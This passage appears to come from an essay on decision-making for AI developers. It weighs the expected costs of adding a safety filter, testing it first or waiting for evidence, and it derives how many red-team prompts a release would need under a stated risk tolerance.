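A developer deciding whether to add a filter can compare the costs of the two possible errors. If it instead requires proof that the filter works before adopting it, or proof that it doesn't before rejecting it, the decision depends on where the burden of proof was placed. Suppose the filter costs $20 million a year and removes either half of the 1 percent risk, which is worth $50 million a year, or a twentieth of it, which is worth $5 million. Leaving the filter out loses $30 million a year if it would have removed half the risk, and adding it loses $15 million a year if it removes only a twentieth. On average, adding the filter is better whenever the chance that it removes half the risk exceeds one in three, even if no test result has reached statistical significance.

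The developer can also gather more evidence. Suppose a one-year test costs $2 million and would show for certain whether the filter is good. Alternatively, the developer could do nothing for two years and learn the answer free from somebody else's research. Over four years, the average gains compared with never adding the filter are:

| Chance the filter is good | Add it now, test, remove it if poor | Test first, then decide | Wait two years |
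|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $37 million | $34 million | $24 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $16 million | $12 million |
| 2% | −$14.3 million | −$0.2 million | $1.2 million |

At 40 percent, the developer should adopt the filter provisionally, because the protection during the test outweighs the risk of a wasted year. At 20 percent, it should test first. At 2 percent, the filter is so unlikely to work that the test isn't worth running. Real tests leave some doubt, which makes both kinds of testing less valuable than in the table.

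Provisional adoption works only if the developer is willing to remove a poor filter. Companies may find it hard to drop a safeguard in public, and the team that runs it will want to keep it. Before switching the filter on, the developer should set an end date and write down which result would justify keeping it. Unlike a filter, a delay can't be reversed, because users can't get back the months they lost, so the developer should decide in advance when the delay will end unless new evidence appears.

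Waiting for evidence about a filter leaves people exposed to the risk if the chatbot is already public. Before release, waiting keeps the model out of attackers' hands, but its future users go without its benefits. A developer can't publish a model's weights provisionally, because it can't take them back.

Kaur derives the strength of evidence needed for a release from how bad each possible error would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the model is acceptable. Starting from even odds, a red-team test that finds no harm would need 915 prompts to reach that standard if the harm rate that counts as dangerous is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. A developer that can't run that many independent prompts needs better testers or a different kind of evidence. Until it has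 one or the other, the model fails the release standard even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.
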